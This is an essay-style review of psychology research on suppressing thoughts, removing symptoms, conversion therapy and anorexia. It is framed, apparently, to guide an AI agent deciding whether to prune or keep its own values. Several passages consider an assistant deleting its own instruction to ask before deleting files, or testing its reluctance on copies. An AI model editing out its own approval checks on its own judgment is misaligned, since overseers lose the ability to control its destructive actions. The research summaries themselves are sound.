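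Three months later, the suppressed fears were still less vivid than before training, but fears that participants had left alone had faded about as much. The two groups no longer differed on the combined measure, though the group that had suppressed fears was still less depressed than at the start. Within that group, the people who had been most anxious at the start had the largest lasting gains, a pattern that did not appear in the other group. The 11 participants who had suppressed fears and had probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were also less depressed and anxious than before.

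By three months, 82 per cent of all participants said they had kept suppressing the fears from the training, although nobody had asked them to. Niczyporuk notes that people who suppressed thoughts more often in those months improved more. The three-month results therefore show how people fare when they can keep using a technique, but provide little evidence about what happens when they stop.

Mamat and Anderson's participants also acknowledged their fears to themselves, writing them down, rating them and recognising them again at every cue. This is closer to Frankfurt's advice to reject a desire openly than to the repression that worried Velleman.

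### Where the evidence stands

Niczyporuk's December 2025 review compares the two lines of research and concludes that healthy people can suppress thoughts, certainly for short periods and apparently for longer ones. She finds the evidence for paradoxical effects unconvincing. The forgetting effect replicates more reliably than the rebound. It also shows fewer signs of publication bias. But several teams have failed to find the forgetting effect, and a large replication across many laboratories was still under way when she wrote.

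The results are less encouraging for people with psychological disorders. In a meta-analysis that Niczyporuk cites, the forgetting effect was not significant in the combined group of people with disorders or high levels of symptoms. Patients with PTSD or obsessive-compulsive disorder keep having intrusive thoughts despite trying to avoid them, and therapies that have them confront those thoughts often help. This seems to conflict with the gains among Mamat and Anderson's most anxious participants, but they had practiced for three days, and Mamat and Anderson suggest that inexperience may explain some of other people's difficulty. Their study included only eleven people with probable PTSD, which is too few to settle the matter.

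Clinicians also have reason to distrust suppression because people who score highly on the standard questionnaire about it tend to have more symptoms. But the questionnaire asks about both having unwanted thoughts and trying to suppress them. When researchers separate the two sets of questions, the unwanted thoughts generally predict symptoms and the attempts at suppression mostly don't. Troubled people may suppress more thoughts because they have more unwanted ones.

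Confronting a painful thought can also do harm. In the 1980s, some clinicians began asking people to talk through a traumatic event soon after it happened, to prevent PTSD. Later studies found this was ineffective or even harmful, and the World Health Organization doesn't recommend it. One possible reason is that going over an event in the first hours strengthens the memory, which would be a form of entrenchment. Some researchers now give people a visual task such as Tetris instead, to interfere with the memory as it forms. Trials with trauma survivors have reported large reductions in intrusive memories, though a recent replication across several laboratories didn't fully support the method.

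Even successful suppression has side effects. People remember unrelated material less well if they see it around the time they are suppressing a memory, perhaps because the effort briefly impairs memory in general. Suppression works less well when people are tired or short of sleep. No experiment has yet tested whether years of suppression would wear down a person's capacity for control, though Niczyporuk suggests doing so.

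### From thoughts to values

A thought is a passing event, while a value is a lasting tendency to care about something. Someone who stops picturing a parent's death still loves the parent. Mamat and Anderson measured how well people remembered their fears, how vivid and upsetting the fears were, and how people felt in general, but not whether anyone cared less about what they were afraid of losing.

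Participants in these experiments could only suppress a thought, not delete its source, so a rebound would show only the effects of suppression. Ironic process theory in particular depends on a mental process that keeps checking for the banned thought. An agent that had fully removed a value, and left no rule against it, would have nothing to check for.

The assistant could accidentally recreate something like the white-bear task. If it replaced its line about asking with "never hesitate before deleting a file", it would read about hesitating at the start of every session. Deleting the old line without replacing it would avoid this. Experiments on human attention can't show whether the new line would make a language model more hesitant.

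This research therefore gives little support to the claim that pruning a value makes it rebound. The rebound after suppression is small at best, may not exist, and has no established connection with removal. Traits that return in a language model after further training need a separate explanation. The white bear experiments don't justify adding a large amount for rebound when an agent estimates the loss from wrongful pruning, though the agent has more reason to worry if it expects to suppress the value for days under strain.

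An unwanted thought may also keep returning for reasons unrelated to suppression. Purdon suggests it may be more useful to see persistent thoughts as internal signs of threat than as products of failed suppression. On that view, an assistant's concern about a shared drive might keep coming back because the drive still has no backup. Suppressing the concern wouldn't make it stronger, but would leave the drive's folders at risk.

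The same problem applies to the fears that Mamat and Anderson's participants learned to suppress. A fear of losing a job may be unpleasant but still prompt someone to save money. The participants felt better after training, but the study didn't test whether they had also become less prepared for the events they feared. Niczyporuk warns that complete suppression could leave people unready for real threats or unable to learn from their mistakes.

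She argues that suppressing the wrong thought does less damage when the suppression is temporary. Someone accused in public might put the accusation out of mind long enough to respond calmly, then consider that evening whether it was true. If they resolved never to think about it again, they would lose the chance to find out that they had done something wrong and to put it right.

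## Treatment trials: removing a behaviour and accommodating it

The suppression experiments tested whether a thought came back, and they followed people for a few months at most. Therapists have long worried that even if an unwanted behaviour stays away, something else will take its place. They also see the opposite mistake, since families often accommodate a child's fears by rearranging their lives around them. Tics and bedtime rituals aren't values, but they last for months or years, and researchers can randomly assign people to treatments that remove them.

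### Does another symptom take its place?

Symptom substitution is the psychoanalytic prediction that if a therapist removes a symptom without treating its cause, another symptom will replace it. In *Whatever happened to symptom substitution?*, Warren Tryon (2008) concluded that psychologists had abandoned the question without answering it, partly because substitution didn't seem to occur and partly because it seemed too hard to study.

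Psyciencia's *¿Qué sucede cuando un síntoma deja de estar presente*, a Spanish-language article based on Tryon's review, quotes the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's explanation of why psychoanalytic theory predicts symptom substitution. In that theory, a neurotic symptom is a compromise between a repressed impulse and the mind's defences against it. If hypnosis or behaviour therapy removes only the symptom, the conflict continues, and the same defences should produce a new symptom. Grünbaum called this prediction risky because it doesn't follow from rival theories and could turn out to be false.

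Most trials of behaviour therapy can't show whether removing one symptom causes another to appear. Researchers who follow up people with phobias usually ask only about phobias, so they would miss a new eating problem. The few studies that did look for new symptoms found almost none. One followed ten people treated for walking problems that no physical illness explained. All ten walked normally by discharge. Over an average of 20 months, two went back to using a wheelchair some of the time, but nobody developed a different disorder. Another study followed 71 women for two to five years after behaviour therapy for vaginismus, a tightening of the muscles that makes intercourse painful, and found no replacement symptoms.

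Tryon found only two case reports that claimed to show substitution. In one, a man lost weight and later regained it, which is a relapse. In the other, therapists tried to stop a four-year-old's thumb-sucking. The child, who had been dry at night, wet the bed twice in the first week and every night in the second, and the therapists gave up. The next week the child wet the bed on four nights and had started thumb-sucking again.

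Tryon objects that thumb-sucking at that age is a natural way for small children to calm themselves, not a symptom of a disorder, and that stopping it too early may have caused the stress that led to the bed-wetting. This is a fair reply to the psychoanalysts, but it should worry an agent considering removing a value. If Tryon is right, the thumb-sucking had a hidden function, and the therapists did harm by removing it.

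A much larger test involved tics, the sudden movements and sounds of Tourette's disorder. Peterson, McGuire and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Examination of Symptom Substitution Associated with Behavior Therapy*, combined two randomized trials with 228 children and adults. About half received behaviour therapy, in which they learned to respond to a tic with an action incompatible with it, such as tensing the opposite muscles for a minute. The rest received information and support, but no advice on controlling their tics. If blocking one tic produces another, the behaviour therapy group should have developed more new tics than the other group.

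Over ten weeks, 62 per cent of people in behaviour therapy and 55 per cent of those in supportive therapy developed a new bothersome tic. The difference wasn't statistically significant, although the data are consistent with a true gap of up to about 20 percentage points. The average number of new tics was almost identical, at 1.25 and 1.26. Yet 45 per cent of people in behaviour therapy improved substantially, compared with 13 per cent of those in supportive therapy.

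One result could easily be mistaken for substitution, and a clinician who saw only the patients given behaviour therapy might well have blamed the therapy. In the first five weeks, 51 per cent of the people who completely lost a tic also gained a new one, compared with 36 per cent of those who hadn't lost any. Peterson and colleagues attribute this to the normal course of Tourette's, in which tics come and go with or without treatment. The equal averages support this explanation, because substitution caused by behaviour therapy would have raised the number of new tics among the people who received it.

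Tics are still a weak test of the psychoanalytic theory, since few doctors now think unconscious conflict causes them. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that a true test would compare behaviour therapy with psychoanalytic treatment. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy or Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy*, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) made that comparison with 70 people who had bulimia. Half had two years of weekly psychoanalytic therapy, which explored the feelings behind their bingeing. The other half had five months of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in 20 sessions that dealt only with the eating disorder.

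Two years after starting treatment, 44 per cent of the CBT patients had stopped bingeing and purging, compared with 15 per cent of those in psychoanalytic therapy. The CBT patients' average depression score fell from about 19 to 7.5, and the psychoanalytic patients ended at much the same level. This is evidence against the idea that CBT only replaced one problem with another, because that should have made patients more anxious or depressed. Bias towards CBT is an unlikely explanation for the results, because two of the researchers had designed the psychoanalytic treatment. Of the 15 CBT patients who had stopped bingeing and purging at five months, 5 had started again by two years.

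According to *Component Model of Addiction Treatment*, 13 per cent of Americans who recovered from one substance use disorder had developed a new one by a later survey, compared with about 27 per cent of those who hadn't recovered. This is some evidence against the common claim that people who give up one addiction take up another. In a smaller study of people who had recovered from cannabis problems, 39 per cent reported that their other addictive behaviours had decreased, 26 per cent that they had increased, and most of the rest some of each.

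Some evidence for substitution comes from a condition that resembles Tourette's. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teenagers suddenly developed violent movements and outbursts that looked like tics but seemed to be linked to stress. Maxwell, Zouki and Eapen (2023), in *Integrated cognitive behavioral intervention for functional tics (I-CBiT)*, describe treating eight young people for this condition. All eight improved, but three developed new problems as their tics faded. One became depressed and suicidal, another had migraines and episodes of dissociation, and a third began vomiting several times a day.

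The tics also seem to have helped some of these patients. The young woman who began vomiting largely stopped having panic attacks when her tics started, and she said a tic would often interrupt an attack. Another girl's parents paid her more attention during her tics and fought less with each other. A third patient felt that people would now judge her for something she couldn't control instead of for her personality.

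Data from eight patients, with no comparison group, can't show that losing the tics caused the new problems, especially since most of the patients had a history of anxiety. The new problems eased with time, medication or further treatment. An earlier report, *Behavior therapy as a test of psychoanalytic theory* (1979), describes four patients who developed radically new symptoms after intensive behaviour therapy. The report predicts this only for the small minority of patients who don't learn better ways to cope.

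The hypothesis is hard to test because it is vague. Psyciencia gives examples based on the psychologist Alan Kazdin's objections. Suppose a man recovers from panic attacks, loses a relative a year later and becomes depressed. His depression could be a substitute for the panic, but it is more likely to be grief. If he starts arguing with his wife instead, they may have been unhappy all along, and the panic may have hidden it. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how soon a replacement should appear. If any new problem counts, however late it comes, no study could refute the prediction.

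Substitution therefore doesn't seem to be a general consequence of removing a symptom, so an agent estimating *L*ₚ, the loss from pruning a sound value, has no reason to add a fixed amount for substitution. But the child's thumb-sucking and the teenagers' tics suggest that an agent should find out what a value does before removing it.

### Finding out what a behaviour is for

Some children with developmental disabilities hit themselves or bang their heads. They may do this because it gets adults' attention, because a teacher then takes away a hard worksheet, or because the sensation is rewarding. The behaviour can look the same in all three cases, just as the assistant's line reads the same whether an engineer or a rival wrote it.

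Iwata, Dorsey and colleagues (1994), in *Toward a functional analysis of self-injury*, a paper that first appeared in 1982, developed an experimental way to tell these cases apart. They watched nine people with developmental disabilities in short, repeated sessions and changed what happened around them from one session to the next. The usual version has four conditions, which *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* (2025) lists as attention, demand, alone and play:

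| Condition | What the therapist does | What frequent self-injury would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ignores the person, but shows concern after each self-injury | It gets attention |
| Demand | Sets a task, but pauses it after each self-injury | It gets the person out of tasks |
| Alone | Leaves the person without company or toys | The sensation is its own reward |
| Play | Offers toys and attention and makes no demands | None in particular, since this is the comparison |

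Six of the nine people consistently injured themselves more in one condition than in the others. The method briefly rewards the behaviour that therapists want to stop, so they have to prevent injuries during the test. In *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent* (2025), for example, therapists responded to each attempt at self-injury by a boy called Gerard by blocking it and giving him 30 seconds of lively attention, such as tickling or dancing.

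Because experiments take time and carry risk, clinicians usually begin with less direct methods. *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* (2024) recommends indirect measures, such as interviews, and direct observation before any experiment. It also warns against leaving self-injury untreated, because in some children mild self-injury becomes severe and chronic. This risk of entrenchment limits how long an investigation should take.

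Some people who injure themselves also restrain themselves. One of them, Gerard, liked to relax with a hand in a wrist cuff. The two behaviours conflict, and the restraint can hide how often the person would otherwise self-injure. *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* describes a study in which researchers dealt with this by running each of the four conditions twice, once with the means of restraint available and once without. An agent with two conflicting values could similarly suspend each value in turn and study the other, as long as it did so somewhere safe.

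Once therapists know what a behaviour achieves, they can teach another way to achieve it. In *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training*, Carr and Durand (1985) first found that children became aggressive, had tantrums or hurt themselves most often when adults paid them little attention or gave them difficult tasks. They then taught four children to ask for what they had been getting by misbehaving. A child who misbehaved for attention learned to ask, "Am I doing good work?", and one who misbehaved when work was too hard learned to say, "I don't understand."

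The children's behaviour improved markedly. Carr and Durand also taught each child a phrase that didn't match the reason for the misbehaviour, and this did little good. A child who wanted help with a worksheet gained nothing from being able to ask for praise. So the improvement didn't come just from learning to speak up or getting extra teaching.

Durand and Carr later taught similar phrases to three students who misbehaved to get out of schoolwork, and tested whether the improvement lasted and carried over to new settings (*Functional communication training to reduce challenging behavior*). They also compared the training with time-out, in which a child who misbehaves briefly loses adult attention. The training was more effective, according to the Hussman Institute for Autism's *communication training more effective than time out to improve behavior*.

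That comparison, from 1992, comes close to testing pruning against replacement. It involved 12 children who misbehaved to get attention, and both methods worked at first. Then adults who knew nothing about the children's treatment took over. The children who had learned to ask for attention continued to behave well, but those treated with time-out began to misbehave again because they still wanted attention and had no other way to get it.

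A meta-analysis by Hurl, Wightman and colleagues (2016), *Does a pre-intervention functional assessment increase intervention effectiveness?*, supports the same conclusion. It combined 19 studies that had compared treatments based on an assessment of the behaviour's function with treatments chosen without one, using the same people for both. The assessment-based treatments reduced problem behaviour much more, with an effect size of 0.85, while the others were hardly better than no treatment, at 0.06. Studies that compare a few people with themselves often produce larger effects than randomized trials, so 0.85 is probably an overestimate. Hurl and colleagues also warn that few of the comparisons met high standards.

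Communication training is less useful when the behaviour is its own reward, because no other person supplies that reward. *Application of the augmented competing stimulus assessment* (2025) describes five people in hospital with a treatment-resistant type of self-injury that was its own reward. Their therapists looked for objects that could compete with the behaviour. An agent may similarly find that it cares about something for its own sake and that nothing else could replace it.

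### When relatives give way

Relatives often make the opposite mistake, called family accommodation, in which they change their own behaviour to spare someone distress. A father may answer the same question about germs thirty times in an evening, and a mother may sleep on her daughter's bedroom floor every night. The child feels better within minutes, so both parent and child have a reason to repeat it. But the child doesn't learn that they would have been safe without the parent's help, or that they could have coped with being afraid.

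Studies of anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have repeatedly found that relatives accommodate more when symptoms are more severe. The correlation is moderate and doesn't establish causation, because a more frightened child will also ask for more accommodation. To find out whether accommodation keeps a disorder going, researchers have to reduce it and see whether the child gets better.

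The psychologist Eli Lebowitz developed a treatment that makes this possible, called SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions). The therapist sees only the parents. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the 2025 plan for a study of a Dutch version, describes 12 weekly one-hour sessions.

Parents first learn to acknowledge that the child is afraid and to express confidence that the child can cope. Next, they list all the ways they accommodate the fear, choose one to change and make a detailed plan. The mother on the bedroom floor might decide to stay for ten minutes at bedtime and then leave. She and her husband tell their daughter about the plan in a letter and follow it even if she protests. Once the plan is working, they choose another accommodation to change.

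Lebowitz and colleagues (2020) tested SPACE in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*. They randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to either CBT for the child or SPACE for the parents. The children's anxiety improved about as much with SPACE as with CBT, within a margin the researchers had set beforehand. Parents in the SPACE group also reduced their accommodation more than parents in the CBT group.

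The trial shows that children who never see a therapist can improve as much as children given a standard treatment. It is weaker evidence that accommodation had been keeping the children anxious, because parents in SPACE also learned to be more supportive, which may have helped by itself. The trial also had no untreated group, so some of the children in both treatments might have recovered anyway.

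Newer studies have extended the method but haven't settled this question. *Tele-SPACE* (2025) reports on 50 mothers who joined video groups through a public clinic. Afterwards, they accommodated less and rated their children as less anxious. These ratings could reflect what the mothers hoped to see, but the children also reported less separation anxiety. The study had no comparison group. The Dutch researchers plan to measure their main outcomes three times a week and stagger the start of treatment across families. If each child improves only after their own family starts treatment, the passage of time will be a less likely explanation.

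### Meeting a need without giving in

Therapists who use communication training give a child what the misbehaviour used to obtain, while parents in SPACE stop giving a child what the child wants out of fear. The difference is whether the child is better off for getting it. A child benefits from a teacher's attention or from help with hard work, so finding a better way of asking is enough. But a girl who learned to ask politely for her mother to sleep on the floor would still be afraid to sleep alone. She needs support while she faces the fear, which parents in SPACE offer from the start.

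A request worth accommodating can become a behaviour to reduce if it is always granted. A boy who asks for a break does less harm than one who bangs his head, but if he gets a break from every worksheet, he will not learn to read. Therapists therefore make children wait a little longer, or do a little more work, before granting a request. *Functional Communication Training* (Tiger, Hanley and Bruzek, 2008) reviews how to put the method into practice and calls it one of the most common and effective treatments for severe behaviour problems.

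SPACE also doesn't require the child to lose the capacity for fear. Like Nesse's smoke detector, that capacity is worth having even if it goes off too often. The parents acknowledge the child's fear without accommodating it, and they can still take it into account when there is real danger.

The assistant could run a functional analysis of its own reluctance to delete files. It could work on copies, so that nothing is at risk, and compare how readily it deletes folders with and without a backup, and when their owner is and isn't available. If it hesitates only when there is no backup, the reluctance probably serves to prevent permanent loss. Moving the folders somewhere recoverable would then prevent that loss without the overnight delay. Scheduling all the company's work around the assistant's questions, by contrast, would be accommodation.

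If the assistant hesitates equally in every condition, the result is harder to interpret, because the line may be useless or may serve a function the assistant didn't think to test, such as providing the record of approvals. A functional analysis can detect only the functions it tests. Iwata and colleagues could work from a short list because attention, escape and sensation explain much self-injury, but nobody has a comparable list for the values of an AI system.

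When a behaviour no longer gets results, it often becomes more frequent before it fades. Peterson and colleagues note that clinicians have sometimes mistaken this increase for symptom substitution. Because of this early increase, SPACE includes extra sessions on handling a child's reactions. An agent that stops giving in to a value should also expect its reluctance to grow at first. A useless habit could produce the same increase as a sound value, so the assistant would do better to judge its reluctance by what happens to the files.

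## Surveys, interviews and case reports

Tics and bedtime rituals are easy to count, but they are hardly things people care about. Many gay, lesbian and bisexual people have tried to remove attractions that conflicted with their religion, and some people with anorexia nervosa have held on to thinness as a value at the risk of their lives. Researchers can't randomly assign people to do either, so they rely mainly on self-reports.

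### Trying to change a sexual orientation

Sexual orientation is a pattern of attraction and not quite a value, but it affects whom people love and how they want to live. Attempts to change it, often called conversion therapy, range from prayer and avoidance to religious counselling and psychotherapy. Nearly all major mental health organisations oppose them.

Dehlin, Galliher and colleagues (2015), in *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Among Current or Former LDS Church Members*, surveyed 1,612 people who belonged, or had once belonged, to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. At least 73 per cent of the men and 43 per cent of the women had tried to change their orientation, usually for years and by several methods. Participants most often used private and religious methods, which they rated the most damaging and least effective. Some reported benefits, such as less depression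 or greater acceptance of their attractions, though acceptance was nearly the opposite of their original goal.

Bradshaw, Dehlin and colleagues used the same survey in *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Through Psychotherapy for LGBQ Individuals* (2015) and found that fewer than 4 per cent reported any change in their core same-sex attraction. By contrast, in *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* (2024), the sociologist Paul Sullins found that 32 per cent of 72 men who had completed such efforts reported moving from mainly homosexual to mainly heterosexual attraction.

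Much of this gap could come from who took part. Sullins used a convenience sample of extremely religious men. *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects* reports that depression fell greatly among people who said therapy had changed their orientation, but a finding about them can't show how often change happens. Memory is a problem too. Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026), in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination*, point out that people who have given up trying to change may now remember their efforts as harmful, while those still trying may see them as helpful.

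Lefevor and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking people about their present attractions in 2022 and 2024. Their team included religious and nonreligious researchers, conservatives and liberals, and they registered their plan in advance. Of 315 current and former Latter-day Saints, 43 were trying to change their attractions in 2022 or had stopped trying within the past year. Two years later, only 16 of those 43 were still trying or had stopped within the past year.

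Same-sex attraction barely changed in either group. On a seven-point scale, it rose by 0.04 among those who had been trying to change and fell by 0.03 among the others. Only 39 people in the first group answered the attraction questions both times, but the spread of their answers makes an average benefit of more than about a fifth of a point unlikely. A few people could still have changed without much effect on the averages.

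The people trying to change were also more depressed, scoring 9.7 on a 27-point scale in 2022, compared with 6.9 for the others. By 2024 the scores were 7.8 and 5.9. The two groups did not differ in suicidality at either time. Lefevor and colleagues did not measure depression before people started trying to change, and 43 per cent of the people they surveyed in 2022 did not return. Trying to change may have made people depressed, or people who were already unhappy about their attractions may have been more likely to try.

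### The dispute over suicide attempts

In 2020, John Blosnich and colleagues reported that people who had received treatment to change their sexual orientation were more likely to have been suicidal. They used Generations, a nationally representative survey of 1,518 American sexual minority adults who were not transgender. About 7 per cent had received this treatment, mostly from religious leaders.

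After adjusting for demographics and for childhood adversity such as abuse, they found that these people had 1.92 times the odds of ever having had suicidal thoughts and 1.88 times the odds of a suicide attempt causing minor or no injury. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds raises a 60 per cent chance to 75 per cent. The odds of an attempt causing serious injury were 1.67 times as high, but this difference was not statistically significant.

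Each additional kind of childhood adversity raised the odds of having had the treatment by 25 per cent, so without the adjustment for adversity, some of the effects of abuse would have looked like effects of treatment. But the researchers couldn't adjust for everything that might lead someone both to seek change and to consider suicide, such as a painful conflict with their faith.

Sullins objected that some people had been suicidal before the treatment. His reanalysis of the same survey appears in *Do Sexual Orientation Change Efforts (SOCE) increase suicidal risk for sexual minorities* (2024), his collection of papers from the dispute. When he excluded suicidality that he classed as occurring before the treatment, the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts fell from 1.92 to 0.44. He concluded that the treatment doesn't increase suicidality and may sharply reduce later attempts.

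The survey asked people only how old they were when they *last* received treatment. Blosnich, Coulter and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting a False Research Narrative*, give the example of someone who attempted suicide at 15 and last had treatment at 17. Sullins would count the attempt as coming before treatment, but treatment could have begun at 14. In other studies, treatment often lasted about four years. Blosnich and colleagues calculated that Sullins might have misclassified 13 of the 20 people whose attempts he placed before treatment. Sullins replied that his conclusions stayed the same when he assumed treatment lasted four or even six years.

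Sullins is right that treatment can't cause a suicide attempt that came before it. But the survey doesn't show when treatment started, so it can't support his conclusion that treatment protects people either. Any correction for timing also has to count comparable periods for both groups. If researchers discard years of a treated person's life but count every year of an untreated person's, the untreated person has more time in which an attempt would count.

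In a second analysis, *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts* (2022), Sullins looked for present harm. Meyer and Blosnich replied in a commentary with almost the same title, *Absence of behavioral harm following non-efficacious sexual orientation change efforts* (2022). They argued that participants were on average about 18 at their last treatment and 33 when they took part in the study, so asking about suicide attempts in the past year would miss most of the harm done around the time of treatment. They also criticized Sullins for adjusting for psychological distress. If the treatment causes distress and distress leads to suicide attempts, comparing only people who are equally distressed will hide the treatment's effect.

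Newer surveys have the same difficulty. In The Trevor Project's *Time Since Exposure to Conversion Therapy and Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (2026), 35 per cent of young people last treated within the past year had attempted suicide during that year, compared with 20 per cent of those last treated more than five years ago. This fits the idea that treatment does harm that fades, but the charity, which opposes conversion therapy, acknowledges that some people may have been sent for treatment because they had attempted suicide.

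The wording of the question also affects how many people report change efforts. According to *Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Change Efforts for Young People*, 9.9 per cent of men in a Canadian study reported conversion efforts by professionals, organisations or religious figures. When the question covered any attempt by the men themselves or by someone with authority over them, 20.6 per cent said yes. Someone who prayed alone for a month and someone sent to a residential camp could both answer yes to the broader question.

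*Conversion Therapy Bans, Suicidality, and Mental Health* (Harrell, 2022) compared American states before and after they banned conversion therapy for minors, so it didn't rely on individual memories. Deaths by suicide fell modestly after the bans. One person's distress can't cause a state to pass a law, so this design largely avoids the dispute about timing. But states that passed bans may also have been growing more accepting in other ways, and the laws generally restrict licensed professionals, who provide only a minority of the treatment.

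This evidence shows that deliberate attempts to change an orientation usually fail, and it suggests that many do harm, though how much is uncertain. It provides little information about what would happen if a change succeeded. The Generations survey included only people who still identified as a sexual minority, so it would have missed anyone who had changed completely and dropped that identity.

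An agent deciding whether to prune a value should therefore also consider how likely the attempt is to work. Suppose the agent is certain that the value is unsound and that keeping it would mean a loss of 60 units. If an attempt to remove it succeeds 4 per cent of the time, the expected benefit is only 2.4 units, and the agent should not try if a failed attempt would do more than 2.5 units of harm. This doesn't assume that being gay is a flaw, because the same reasoning applies even to an undoubted flaw if attempts to remove it are painful and rarely work.

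The other value in a conflict may be easier to change. About half of Lefevor and colleagues' participants no longer identified as Latter-day Saints, although all had been baptised into the church. Those who were trying to change their orientation were also more religious and held more traditional beliefs about it. Revising those beliefs carries a risk too, because people who leave a church can lose friends and family. But someone who asks only how to remove an attraction has already decided that the attraction should change rather than the beliefs.

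### Thinness as a value

Anorexia gives the clearest human example of wrongful honouring. In the early 2000s, Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and colleagues interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They also gave the patients a standard test of the ability to make treatment decisions, which checks whether a person understands the relevant facts and can reason about them.

The patients generally did well on the test, and many knew that they could die. But some cared more about being thin than about their health. One said she didn't really want to die, but that losing weight was the main thing. For some, the illness had also become part of their identity, which recovery seemed to threaten.

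Other patients felt differently. *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* reports that 29 young women whom Hope, Tan and colleagues later interviewed described anorexia as a struggle and weren't content with it as a "life choice". *Problems of Control* adds that participants in Tan's studies found it very hard to eat or accept treatment even when they wanted to. A patient may therefore refuse food because she values thinness, or because she can't bring herself to eat even though she values recovery more.

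Some ethicists argue that the value a patient with anorexia places on thinness is pathological, meaning that it comes from the illness and undermines her ability to choose, even if she can explain her choice well. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* sets out the objection that this reasoning can be circular. A doctor may decide that a patient's values are pathological because she has anorexia, and then that her refusal of treatment doesn't count because her values are pathological. Nothing she said could then show that she had made a real choice.

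Doctors who treat eating disorders disagree about whether patients with anorexia have the capacity to make appropriate decisions. For *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) gave such doctors a description of a patient who refused treatment. In Japan, 23 per cent believed that patients with anorexia lack this capacity, compared with 32 per cent in Britain and 35 per cent in the United States. Those who thought capacity was impaired put more emphasis on the patient's values.

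A better argument would rely on evidence other than the diagnosis, such as whether the patient cared about thinness before she became ill and whether she still cares as much when she has eaten enough to think clearly. *'Terminal anorexia'*, written by someone with the illness, recalls that in early 2022, at a much lower weight, the writer would probably have wanted a diagnosis that gave them permission to die. They later came to hope for a life with some purpose, though they don't expect a cure. They also insist that they had the capacity to decide at the time, and that a person can have capacity and still be conflicted.

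This account doesn't prove that the earlier wish was inauthentic. The later self judges by different values, as with Pettigrew's changing selves, and people who died can't report how they would have felt. But a strong wish that weakens as someone's physical condition improves seems a poor basis for an irreversible choice.

The case against honouring the value a patient places on thinness also doesn't depend on whether that value is authentic. Most patients with anorexia care about other things, such as friends, studies or staying alive, and starvation threatens all of them. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies covering 33,176 patients. Across 22 of those studies combined, patients died at about five times the rate of other people of the same age and sex. Suicide accounted for 21 per cent of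 the deaths and heart problems for 19 per cent.

That ratio may be too high for patients in general, because most of the studies came from specialist clinics and the review excluded studies in which nobody died. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*, which used English medical records, found a death rate about 3.5 times that of a comparison group. *L*ₕ, the loss from honouring an unsound value, is very large even at the lower figure.

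A doctor can still listen to what a patient says about thinness. The patient may feel that her weight is the only thing she can control, and a doctor who knows this could help her gain control elsewhere. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* mentions that battles for control with staff can make it harder for patients to accept treatment. So refusing to discuss the value she places on thinness may strengthen it, but a doctor who agrees to a dangerously low weight would be helping her pursue thinness.

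### No bad parts

Internal Family Systems therapy (IFS) turns this kind of listening into a general method. Richard Schwartz, a family therapist, developed it in the 1980s after clients described parts of themselves that seemed to argue with one another. He holds that no part of a person is bad. He thinks painful experiences force parts into extreme roles, and that each part keeps trying to protect the person, even when the results are terrible.

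IFS distinguishes three kinds of extreme part. Exiles carry the pain of earlier experiences, managers try to prevent that pain from returning, and firefighters try to stop it when it does, for instance through drinking or binge-eating. The client talks to managers and firefighters, learns what they fear, and asks their permission to approach the exile. If the exile's pain eases, the others can take on less extreme roles.

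Kaj Sotala at first thought this sounded like nonsense, but he later tried to show how something similar could arise in a machine. He imagines a robot that learns by trial and error and has to avoid disasters such as burning its hand on a stove. The robot stores the situations that came before each disaster and uses them to train an alarm, which goes off when a new situation looks similar. One subsystem, the manager, learns to block any action likely to set off the alarm. If the alarm goes off anyway, another subsystem, the firefighter, does whatever will silence it fastest.

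These programs don't need personalities, but they can conflict, and the robot may not know why it keeps putting off making breakfast. The manager has learned to keep the alarm quiet, which doesn't necessarily keep the robot safe. It may stop the robot from thinking about stoves, so the robot never finds out that the new stove has a guard. A firefighter program may distract the robot with pictures while the kitchen is on fire.

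Sotala's model supports only part of what Schwartz claims. It explains why a harmful habit might have begun as protection, but also how the habit could stop protecting anything. Sotala offered the model as an argument that something like IFS *could* be true, and noted that there was little published evidence for the therapy.

Richard Ngo makes a practical case for listening to every part of a person, because he thinks many inner conflicts come from fear. Suppose one part of someone wants to give more to charity and another wants to spend the money on holidays with friends. Fear of seeming selfish may partly drive the first, and fear of seeming dull to friends may partly drive the second. Each part has a reason to attack the other and hide its own fear. Listening to both can bring these fears into the open, where evidence that the feared result won't happen can weaken them, much as exposure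 therapy weakens a phobia.

Ngo says every part deserves sympathy, including parts whose strategies are harmful and deeply misguided. Someone could accept this argument for listening without giving those strategies any weight. Ngo also admits he isn't sure there is a clear line between listening to a part and inventing one.

Critics of the parts model offer a simpler explanation. A person does something, it brings relief, and so they learn to do it again. Someone who learned as a child that serious work has to be stressful may still panic at every deadline, although the panic no longer helps. On this view, the panic comes from a learned rule, not from a part that intends to protect the person. The critics would tell the person, "You learned this because it worked then", without adding that some part of them still means well.

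Defenders reply that imagining a part with good intentions helps people discover things. They describe people who came for help with procrastination and assumed the impulse to avoid work was stupid. When asked to suppose the impulse might be right, some realised they hated their jobs. The critics answer that people could discover the same thing just by imagining a harder day's work and noticing how it feels.

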